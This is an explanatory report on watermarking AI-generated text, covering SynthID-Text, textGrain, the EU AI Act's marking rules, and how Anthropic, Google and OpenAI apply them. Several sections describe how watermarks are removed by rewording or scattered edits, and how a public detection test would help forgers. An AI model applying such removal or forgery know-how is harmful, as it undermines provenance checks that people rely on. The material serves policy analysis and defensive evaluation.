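Some answers leave almost no room for a watermark because changing their words would make them wrong. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives the example of reciting a poem by Wordsworth. The test works best on long answers that could have been worded in many ways, such as essays and scripts.

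Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also increase that certainty. Their published tests used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results may overstate how well the same settings would work on a current Gemini model. Editing also weakens the watermark, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the test's confidence.

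### Watermark tests and guesses based on style

Many tools advertised as detectors of AI writing are classifiers that compare a text's style with examples of human and machine writing. They don't look for a watermark. OpenAI released one of these classifiers in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate.

Style-based classifiers can be used on text from any model, including models whose providers add no watermark. But they work less well on kinds of text missing from their training data, and Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that these classifiers may wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers more often. The differences they depend on may also shrink as models learn to write more like people.

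A watermark test scores text using a secret key, not by how much it sounds like a machine. Because a person's style has no connection to the key, a student who writes stiff, formulaic English should be no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged, as long as the test ignores repeated phrases. The provider can calculate or measure the false positive rate in advance.

A positive result still doesn't prove that the user did anything wrong. In one of Google DeepMind's illustrations, a user asks Gemini to make an email sound more professional, and the test gives the new version a 99.9% probability of having the watermark, though the message is still the user's. A negative result proves even less, because the passage may come from a person or another company's model, or it may be Gemini's but too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the test to detect the watermark.

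As with flags for harmful exchanges, most watermark flags can be wrong when few texts are watermarked. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, calculate that if 0.1% of documents are watermarked, a test that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest is correct in only 47.4% of its flags. At the 1% false positive rate in Google's experiments, only about 8% of flags would be correct. A university that wanted to discipline students on this evidence would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more watermarked essays.

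Testing a text for several companies' watermarks makes a false positive more likely. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, a human-written text has about a 1% chance of being flagged by at least one of ten tests, and about a 10% chance with a hundred tests.

### Who can run the test

Google published the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024, so other developers can watermark their own models. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends using 20 to 30 secret numbers as keys, each of which adds one layer. The developer then trains a test for that set of keys on at least 10,000 examples. Google's *SynthID* explains that the test can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and that developers can adjust the two thresholds between these verdicts. Developers must keep the keys private, or other people could put the same watermark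 on their own text.

This software can't check text for Gemini's watermark because it doesn't include Google's keys. People who run open models themselves can also leave the watermark off.

Google has extended the watermark beyond the Gemini app to text from the Gemini API, the service through which other companies' software uses Gemini, and from two of its tools for developers, AI Studio and Antigravity. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer asked about the API because EU law now requires providers to mark AI-generated text. A Google employee first replied that the API's text had no watermark, then corrected this in August 2026 after checking with colleagues.

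Developers in the thread then asked how they could verify this, and Google replied that no public tool can test text from the API. The company is developing text support for a commercial checking service but gave no release date.

In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts images, video and audio and looks for watermarks added by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. It doesn't accept text, so a teacher can use it to check a picture in a student's essay but not the writing. A year earlier, Aaronson had complained that many of his university colleagues were begging him for a way to check students' work.

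Outsiders can try to find a watermark without the key. They ask a model to choose between the same few words many times, vary the text just before the choice, and look for preferences that depend on that text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published version of this method on an open model that he had watermarked with SynthID-Text. The method found the watermark at first but missed it after he made one change to the software, which extended repeated context masking to sequences in the prompt. The method has the model copy a number from the prompt just before it chooses a word. The modified software treated the copied sequence as already used and switched off the watermark for that choice.

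He then tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark. Ten versions of the published method found nothing. A redesigned version found a strong preference that was absent from two older Claude models. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. An open model with no watermark later showed a preference of about the same size. The best evidence is that one of the two older models developed a similar preference, without refusing any requests, after Anthropic listed both as watermarked. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but only someone with the key could confirm it.

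## The EU rule on marking AI text and how Anthropic applies it

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text because EU law now requires providers to mark AI-generated text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

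### Standards, exceptions and dates

The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that Article 50(2) doesn't name a technique or define these four standards. The European Commission paid an independent expert to assess how well existing methods could meet them. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, takes "effective" to mean that a method can tell AI text from human text, and "robust" to mean that the mark survives editing. A "reliable" mark works consistently across different uses and is hard to forge, and "interoperable" means that one test could work for every provider.

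Providers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. Correcting commas is clearly exempt and writing a letter from three bullet points clearly isn't, but "make this sound more professional" could be either. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines explain standard editing. According to Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, the guidelines also explain how the duty applies to source code and to output that only other machines will read. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

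Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to tell readers that AI was used. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that a fully AI-written article can therefore appear without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread gets a watermark.

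Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that July gave providers until 2 December to bring systems already on the market into compliance.

### The Code of Practice

A separate Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content turns the four standards into detailed commitments. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), independent academics drafted it with more than 100 participants from industry, universities and civil society. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, and about 190 organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

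Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it creates neither a presumption nor conclusive proof of compliance, according to Delbianco and colleagues, who wrote after the Commission had approved it. Verfassungsblog had predicted that it would create a presumption. Large providers still have a strong practical reason to sign, because a company that doesn't has to show by other means that its method is adequate. It may also have to compare that method with the Code and answer more questions from the authorities.

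The Code requires most content to be marked with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text loses its metadata when somebody copies it, so for such text the Code accepts a watermark alone, and requires one if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

That threshold determines when signatories must mark a text, but a test may need a much longer passage to detect the mark reliably. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). At a false positive rate of 1%, their test detected 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. They used the simplest test, which averages all the scores, so a trained test would probably detect more.

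Editing increases the length a test needs. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so the score keeps its watermark only if all five stay the same. Delbianco and colleagues consider an editor who replaces each token independently with probability δ. The share of scores that survive is

(1 − δ)⁵

If the editor replaces one token in ten, 59% of the scores are unaffected. The test can't separate these from the spoilt scores, so it has to average them all and needs about 2.9 times as much text (1/0.59²). A test that gave a clear answer from 200 unedited tokens would need about 570 after the edit.

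Signatories must also offer a way to test for their marks. They must measure how well the marks survive ordinary changes such as paraphrasing and translation, let users download signed results, and make their watermark tests interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can restrict access to a text watermark test if its results might mislead people, but only until sufficiently reliable tests exist. During that time, they must still provide useful access, particularly to verified experts with a legitimate need.

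Puccetti completed the Commission's study in January 2026, before the Code was final, and found that no existing method meets all the requirements. If a mark survives editing, someone can change what a marked text says and make the provider seem responsible for the new version. If any edit breaks the mark, as with a digital signature, it is hard to forge but easy to remove. Combining watermarks with signed metadata helps, but a forger can strip the metadata and then alter the text. The study still recommends both for general-purpose text generation, and metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports.

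### How Anthropic marks Claude's output

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies it in the model itself, so text is watermarked whether a customer uses the Claude app, the coding tool Claude Code, or Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

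The watermark affects only words that Claude chooses, which largely answers Stan's complaint about proofreading. Suppose Claude returns a 400-token email in which it freely chose only 20 tokens and copied the rest from the user's draft. In the one-layer example with "cold" and "chilly", a freely chosen word scores 1 about 62% of the time, and a copied word 50%. The email would contain 202.4 ones on average. An unwatermarked email would average 200, typically varying by 10, so the test would almost certainly miss the watermark. If Claude had translated the email, it would have chosen every word, and the expected total would be 248.

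Stan is still right that Anthropic marks more than the law requires, since the watermark stays on during exempt tasks. Heavier editing can also leave a detectable mark on someone else's work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with AI watermarks in them. Anthropic acknowledges that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

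Anthropic adds signed metadata to files under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't produce new signatures, so Anthropic can share it without helping anyone forge its signature. A text watermark lacks this protection, because the same secret key both places the mark and tests for it.

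According to Anthropic, neither kind of mark identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. Outsiders can't confirm this for the text watermark. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a provider could give each customer a different key and later identify the source of a passage by finding the key that matches. The text would not need to contain any extra information, and no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could rule it out.

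Anthropic also warns that the watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, though in code it can still affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments.

### What providers had delivered by December

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, so the company has extended marking to many models released before August. Text from six of the older models may lack the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling settings.

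Anthropic offers the watermark test as a private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can use it too. Everyone else can only check files for signed metadata, with the free Claude Content Checker.

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024, but its public checking site doesn't accept text. OpenAI started later. In October, Rijo (2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*) reported that OpenAI's API customers could opt in to watermarking and that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU within weeks.

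On the day of the December deadline, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large providers still struggled to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective test. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable but doesn't specify who must be able to detect it, and the Code allows restricted access, so the lack of a public test doesn't by itself put a signatory in breach.

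### The complaint that marking degrades writing

Anthropic's announcement in August caused an immediate backlash. Users complained that the watermark would spoil Claude's writing, especially its code, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

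Two of the academics who chaired the drafting of the Code rejected the complaint. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters therefore set the limit at 200 tokens, after discussing it with major providers. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed.

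The threshold makes little difference to Claude's users, because Anthropic watermarks all text from its supported models, including short answers. Exempting short answers would be hard for any provider, since the watermark has to start with the first token, before the answer's length is known. The watermarking method does more than the threshold to protect Claude's quality, because SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary form leaves the average probability of each word unchanged at any length.

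Nemecek and colleagues tested that form on 500 open-ended questions. For each question, they generated one answer with the watermark and one without it, using the same random seed (the number that starts the random draws). They also generated a second unwatermarked answer with a different seed, to measure how much answers vary without the watermark. The watermark lowered perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another model to predict, by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama. Changing the seed made no difference on Gemma and raised perplexity by 1.5% on Llama. A model that compared unlabeled answers with and without the watermark showed almost no preference.

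The results for code were less clear. On 364 programming problems, 61.8% of Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% without the watermark. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a statistically significant drop. A method that leaves average probabilities unchanged shouldn't reduce the average pass rate, but this holds only when averaging over many keys. With fixed keys, the ten programs the researchers generated for each problem would tend to be more alike, so a few unlucky problems could have had a large effect. Whatever the cause, the drop was small, so the users' fear seems exaggerated. Detecting the watermark in code was a bigger problem, because the detection test did only slightly better than chance.

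None of this was measured on Claude. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found the watermark had no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it hasn't released matching answers with and without it. It also cites Google's comparison of ratings on Gemini, which is good evidence about the method but not about Anthropic's settings.

Quality ratings could also miss changes in how a model behaves. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports research suggesting that watermarks can make models less secure. One possible cause is that a fixed key makes a model's responses less varied. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time. With the watermark, it might refuse some wordings almost every time and answer others almost every time, even if the average stayed at 95%. Providers should therefore repeat their safety tests with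 the watermark on.

### Who may run the watermark test

Providers usually justify private tests by arguing that someone could use a public test to confirm that they had removed a watermark, or to add a watermark to text that the provider's model didn't generate. A forger might do the latter to blame a company for a defamatory sentence or to fabricate evidence of compliance.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a public test would help attackers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, simulated attackers with different levels of access to the test. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded against Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark with a single key.

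| What the public test reveals | Removal by rephrasing the text | Forgery by changing 10% of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no public test | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 81.4% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 56.3% |

Keeping the test private does little to prevent watermark removal, since 70.4% of attempts succeeded without access to it. Privacy mainly helps against forgery, but a public test that gives only a verdict barely increased that risk. Detailed scores are dangerous, and even a single probability for the whole text reveals nearly as much as separate token scores. A public website should therefore not display results such as "99.9% likely to be watermarked".

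This conflicts with what auditors need. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release tests that report scores, because a bare verdict doesn't let outsiders measure how close a text came to the threshold or how much editing weakens the mark. Giving the public a verdict and accredited auditors the scores can meet both needs. Nemecek and colleagues mention such an arrangement, but nobody accredits these auditors yet.

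Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys, one of which the model chooses at random for each token. The provider builds a public test from one key and keeps the other secret. Genuine text should score about equally well on both keys, whereas a forger who can see only the public test will tend to raise only the public score.

Suppose unwatermarked text scores 1 per token on average with either key. A genuine passage of 300 tokens might score 375 with each key, while a forgery might score 400 with the public key and 300 with the secret one. Chance typically shifts the gap between the two scores by only about 25, so a gap of 100 is strong evidence of tampering.

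The defence is only partial. When the public test revealed token scores, attackers who anticipated the second check still forged up to 44.7% of texts undetected. The public half is also harder to detect because only half of the tokens carry its pattern. A reader would need roughly four times as much text as with a single-key watermark to get equally strong evidence, which is a serious drawback because 200 tokens are often too few already.

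The Code allows restrictions on access because results can be unreliable, which is a better reason for caution than tampering. A teacher who pastes in one paragraph may treat a false positive as proof of cheating. Restricting access doesn't prevent that mistake, because schools and universities can apply to use Anthropic's test. It does make the result harder to challenge, because an accused student isn't eligible to use the test. Nemecek and colleagues similarly object that the provider calibrates the test, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results.

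The evidence therefore favours a public test that returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "inconclusive", with a limit on the number of queries and published error rates for each length of text. The "inconclusive" option gives users slightly more information than a plain yes or no, so providers should check that it doesn't help forgers before they release the test.

Even if every provider opened its test, readers would still have to know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key, so a reader would have to consult 100 systems. Puccetti suggests a central website that checks a text's metadata, then sends the text to each participating provider's test. Because false positives add up across tests, each test would need a very strict threshold, which would make short watermarked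 passages even harder to detect.

A shared watermark would avoid this problem but create a single point of failure. *ByteMark* (2026) proposes one that works across different companies' models, and warns that losing its key would expose every participant's watermark.

### Text in Chinese and Californian law

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, rely mainly on visible labels. Services that generate text must put a notice in or around it, for example at the beginning or end, and must record the text's origin in file metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Readers can understand a visible notice without a key or a test, but it is easy to delete.

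California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free tool that checks for them. Lawmakers postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day the EU rule took effect. The Act guarantees public access to detection tools, which the EU's Code lets providers restrict, but it doesn't cover text.

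## OpenAI's textGrain: how a watermark fares on short and edited text

OpenAI had a text watermark years before EU law required one, but decided not to release it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that it had been ready for nearly a year when the company dropped it in 2024. Almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been* quotes two further concerns. The watermark survived light paraphrasing but not wholesale rewriting, and OpenAI's research suggested that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. This last concern is about correct detections, since readers might hold the use of ChatGPT against these writers.

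The EU rule weakens the commercial objection, because a user who leaves ChatGPT to avoid a watermark will find one in Gemini and Claude too. In August 2026, Information Age reported that OpenAI planned to mark text but hadn't explained how or when. OpenAI explained both on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and the rollout is correspondingly cautious.

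According to Rijo, eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU get the watermark by default, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI doesn't watermark text from those products elsewhere, whereas Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the watermark test, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't identify the user or the conversation. OpenAI doesn't offer the test publicly because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, although anyone can use its checker for images and audio.

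### Blocks, columns and an entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain, like Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme and Google's tournament sampling, leaves each word's average probability unchanged. Unlike Gumbel-max, it limits how much the key can reduce the model's randomness.

Before each token, the software uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the whole vocabulary into a few blocks, fill a table with a random-looking score for every combination of block and column, and pick one of the columns, each equally likely. It must then set how strongly that column influences the choice of block.

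Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out this step as an optimisation problem. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities, π(b, j), for block b and column j. Its rows must add up to the model's own block probabilities, and its columns must have equal totals. Among all such tables, textGrain uses the one that solves

maximise Σ π(b, j) × G(b, j), subject to D(π) ≤ β × H

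G(b, j) is the keyed score, and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. D(π) measures how far the coupling departs from independence, which equals the entropy that knowing the column removes from the choice of block. The constant β, between 0 and 1, is the entropy budget. After obtaining the coupling, the software draws a block using the probabilities in the selected column, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's original probabilities.

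Suppose there are two columns and two blocks of one word each, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first word's keyed scores are 1.5 in column 1 and −0.5 in column 2, and the second word's are −1.0 and 0.8. Pairing the first word with column 1 and the second with column 2 therefore gives the higher scores.

| Share of entropy removed | Chance of first word in column 1 | Chance of first word in column 2 | Average chance of first word | Average score |
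|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.26 |
| 13% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.64 |
| 63% | 100% | 20% | 60% | 1.02 |

With no budget, the word is independent of the column, so there is no watermark. With a budget of about 63%, column 1 always gives the first word and column 2 gives it 20% of the time. The first word's average probability is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6, as before.

The 63% comes from comparing entropies, using natural logarithms. The original choice has an entropy of 0.673. Column 1 has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain, and column 2, a choice between 20% and 80%, has an entropy of 0.500, so the average is 0.250. The key has therefore removed 0.423 of the original 0.673, or 63%. A larger budget would change nothing in this example, because column 1 already gives the first word 100% of the time.

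The remaining 37% gives the user some variety. Gumbel-max always picks the same word when a context and its probabilities recur, but with textGrain, a context that selects column 2 can still produce either word. This variety also weakens the watermark. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that no scheme that preserves the average probabilities can get more evidence from a token than the entropy the scheme removes.

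To test a passage, the software recreates the blocks, scores and column for each token and looks up the token's score. It converts that score to a number Y between 0 and 1. If the text has no watermark, Y is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The software then adds up −ln(1 − Y) across the tokens, as in the test for Gumbel-max. It counts repeated sequences of preceding tokens only once.

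### OpenAI's figures for short and edited passages

Rijo reports that OpenAI's test, at a target false positive rate of 1%, detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens, so near that threshold the test would miss about one passage in five, even on a subject where the watermark is easier to detect.

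Psychology suits the watermark because most psychological ideas can be explained in many ways. OpenAI reports "substantially lower" detection rates for content with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. This is because the entropy budget is a share of the model's entropy, which is low when the next word is predictable. If the next word has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is only 0.056, a twelfth of the entropy in the example with 0.6 and 0.4, so even a budget of 100% leaves little room for a pattern. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with computer code, where the next token is often nearly certain.

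Editing has a larger effect. According to Rijo, the share of passages in which the test found the watermark dropped to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. As in SynthID-Text, each score depends on five tokens, so replacing a quarter of the tokens at scattered points leaves the watermark in only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the scores. If the same number of changes all fall in one paragraph, nearly 75% of the scores keep it. A long passage can also lose more scores than a short one and still be detected. The 17% figure therefore can't be generalized to every text length, subject and pattern of edits.

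OpenAI also says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta on a competing watermark, ran their own comparison using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer ELI5 questions. They adjusted the schemes to allow similar variety in the answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, textGrain and SynthID-Text were each detected in 89% of 200-token answers, and Meta's TextSeal2 in 91%, a difference well within the margin of error. This result from a competitor supports OpenAI's claim that textGrain matched SynthID-Text. The detection rates are higher than OpenAI's 80% despite the stricter threshold, probably because the model and questions left more freedom in word choice.

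The schemes differed more when the researchers turned on speculative sampling, the drafting method that speeds up commercial services. TextSeal2 stayed at 89%, while textGrain fell to 67% and SynthID-Text to 50%. OpenAI's method for combining textGrain with speculative sampling brought textGrain back up to 84%, but each round of drafting produced 5% fewer tokens. The textGrain calculation also adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's main implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal one. A provider that wants fast answers may therefore have to accept a weaker watermark than laboratory tests suggest.

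### Why textGrain is harder to detect after edits

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee conclude from a mathematical analysis that heavy editing hides textGrain sooner than it hides Gumbel-max. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of positions keep the watermark after editing. A larger p means heavier editing. The model's chance of writing something other than its favourite token is n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. As texts get longer, a reliable test exists when

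textGrain: p + q < 1/2

Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

and beyond these limits no test works. The result for textGrain assumes a fixed number of columns, as in OpenAI's default settings, and an entropy budget that doesn't shrink as texts get longer.

If a text has 10,000 tokens and the model has a 10% chance of choosing something other than its most likely token, q is 1/4. The textGrain limit is then p = 1/4, so about 10% of positions must keep the watermark. For Gumbel-max the limit is p = 3/8, or about 3% of positions. If the text is so unpredictable that q is 0, both limits are 1%. These percentages only illustrate the formulas, because the theorems describe the limit as texts become very long and omit constants that matter at any particular length.

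The difference comes from unlikely words. Gumbel-max usually picks a word with a probability of 1% only if its keyed number is extremely high, about 0.99 on average. A few such numbers can stand out among thousands that editing has made random again. In textGrain, the watermark can make any given score at most m times as likely as it would be by chance, where m is the number of columns. With two columns, no single score can be strong evidence, so the test needs many slightly high ones.

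textGrain's weakness comes from using a small, fixed number of columns. Adding columns makes the watermark easier to detect, up to a point, but also increases the computation needed for each token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee rule out the entropy budget, which deliberately limits the key's influence, as the cause. Their toy version of Gumbel-max removes exactly as much entropy as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain doesn't.

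Gumbel-max reaches its wider limit only with tests for extreme scores. A test that adds up the scores reaches p + q = 1/2 for both schemes. For textGrain with fixed columns, OpenAI's sum can therefore detect the watermark in very long texts whenever any test can. But when a fixed share of the watermark survives, the chance of missing it falls more slowly with text length for the sum than for the best possible test.

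Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that achieves the best rate. It counts how many scores fall in the top half of the range expected by chance, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, along with some evenly spaced levels in between. It then calculates

T = max over u of [n × kl(F(u), u) + ln w(u)]

Here u is the share of scores expected above a level by chance, and F(u) is the share found above that level. The function kl measures how surprising the difference is, and the test considers only levels where F(u) is larger than u. The weights w(u) add up to 1 and penalize the test for checking many levels. The test flags a text when T exceeds ln(1/α), where α is the target false positive rate.

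In a passage of 200 scores, for example, an average of 12.5 would fall in the top sixteenth by chance. If 30 fall there, the first term is 9.6 and the penalty is 3.2, so T is at least 6.4. This is above the 4.6 needed for a false positive rate of 1%.

The new test uses the same inputs as OpenAI's and doesn't require the budget, the model's probabilities or the amount of text that has been edited, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing the watermark. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much the test would help on a 200-token passage. It also leaves the detailed proofs to a later version, and its theorems assume fresh keyed randomness at every position, although real text contains repetition.

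### Can any watermark survive every rewriting?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a strong watermark, one that nobody can remove without spoiling the text, is impossible. A test with few false positives can flag only a small share of the possible good answers to a question, so there must be equally good answers that it doesn't flag. Someone who can move from one good answer to another, and can tell when the quality has dropped, will eventually reach one of these, even without the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

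The theorem depends on those two abilities, and Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) question both in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. In their experiments, texts still had traces of the original after hundreds of changes, and automated quality judges often made mistakes. The attack from the theorem removed the watermark only about a quarter of the time, or about a tenth of the time when counting only texts that people judged to still be good.

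This reply shows only that the theorem's assumptions poorly described the tools available in 2025, so the theorem itself still holds. Better language models are likely to rewrite and judge text better, which would bring practice closer to the theorem. The reply also tests only one kind of attack, and ordinary rephrasing did much better against Gumbel-max in experiments by Milis and colleagues. According to Rijo's summary of OpenAI's own results, textGrain mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

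The practical evidence therefore suggests that anyone determined to remove a watermark is likely to succeed. A watermark is more useful for text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as an article that a website publishes straight from a chatbot. If somebody has edited the text without trying to remove the watermark, detection depends on the text's length and on how many unbroken runs of the original remain.

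### False positive rates with one fixed key

Even on unedited text, a watermark is useful only if its test rarely flags human writing. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests keep to their stated false positive rates and found two reasons they may not.

The mathematical guarantee on the false positive rate usually holds on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average is 1%, as promised, but a provider that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human texts for as long as it uses that key.

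Bad keys arise because people use the same word sequences again and again. If a red-green key happens to put the most common words after "the" on the green list, it raises the score of almost every English text. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys per scheme on 12 collections of text, with up to 10,000 passages in each, and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of unwatermarked passages at a target of 1%. For red-green and Gumbel-max, around a tenth of keys were bad on ordinary web text. For textGrain, the average false positive rate was close to 1% on every collection, and no more than 4.5% of keys were bad on any of them. Some of these bad keys flagged more than twice the target rate. The researchers rebuilt OpenAI's test from its technical report, so the real one may behave somewhat differently.

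The schemes with fewer bad keys use four preceding tokens instead of one. Any particular run of four tokens is rare, so no single coincidence affects many texts. When the researchers changed a simplified red-green test from one preceding token to four, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web text and from 8.1% to 1.6% on code, where licence notices and templates repeat long phrases. But using four tokens also makes the watermark more fragile. If scattered edits changed a quarter of the tokens, 24% of scores would survive, compared with 56% when using one preceding token.

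The other problem affects tests whose threshold comes from examples. The trained version of Google's SynthID-Text test has no formula for its false positive rate, so a developer runs it on human-written text and sets the threshold so that the test flags 1% of it. This corrects for a bad key, but it works only if later texts resemble the examples. When Dao and colleagues set thresholds on web text, the test did well on more web text from the same source. On Python code, all 1,000 keys were bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unwatermarked programs. In about half of the 12 collections almost none of the keys were bad, and in the rest almost all of them were. Thresholds also became less accurate as the texts got newer relative to the examples.

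The results mean that a stated rate of 1% is incomplete without a description of the texts used to measure it. They don't establish that Google or Anthropic wrongly flags a third of human programs, because neither company has published the details of its tests, and either may use different examples or a separate threshold for code.

A much stricter threshold can deal with bad keys. If a test's average false positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise those keys alone would push the average higher (0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%). The chance of drawing a bad key or being wrongly flagged by a good one is then at most 1%. With this threshold, none of the keys was bad for any scheme with a formula for its false positive rate. Setting the threshold from examples would take at least 40,000 human texts per key, and it would still fail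 on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

At the stricter threshold, textGrain still detected 99.9% of 1,000-token passages, but detection falls much more for short passages. Assuming total scores follow a normal distribution, a rough estimate from OpenAI's figures is that a test that finds 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% threshold would find fewer than a fifth of them at 0.0025%. For 400-token passages, the rate would fall from 95% to less than half. A provider can avoid some of this loss by testing its key on large amounts of human writing and replacing it if it does badly.

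### What a result proves about authorship

A positive result is evidence that a model using the provider's key chose many of the words, though it may have been translating or polishing somebody's own work. The strength of the evidence depends on both error rates. Suppose a university believes, before testing an essay, that there is a 20% chance it contains watermarked ChatGPT text. The table shows how a result should change that estimate.

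| Detection rate | False positive rate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (unedited, 200 tokens) | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 17% (a quarter of the words changed) | 1% | 81% | 17% |
| 17% (a quarter of the words changed) | 2% (bad key) | 68% | 17% |

For an edited essay, a negative result barely changes the estimate, and a positive one leaves too much doubt to justify punishing the student without other evidence. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the same key gives the same words the same scores. Testing more of the student's essays may help less than it seems to, since a phrase the student uses often could match the key by chance in each of them.

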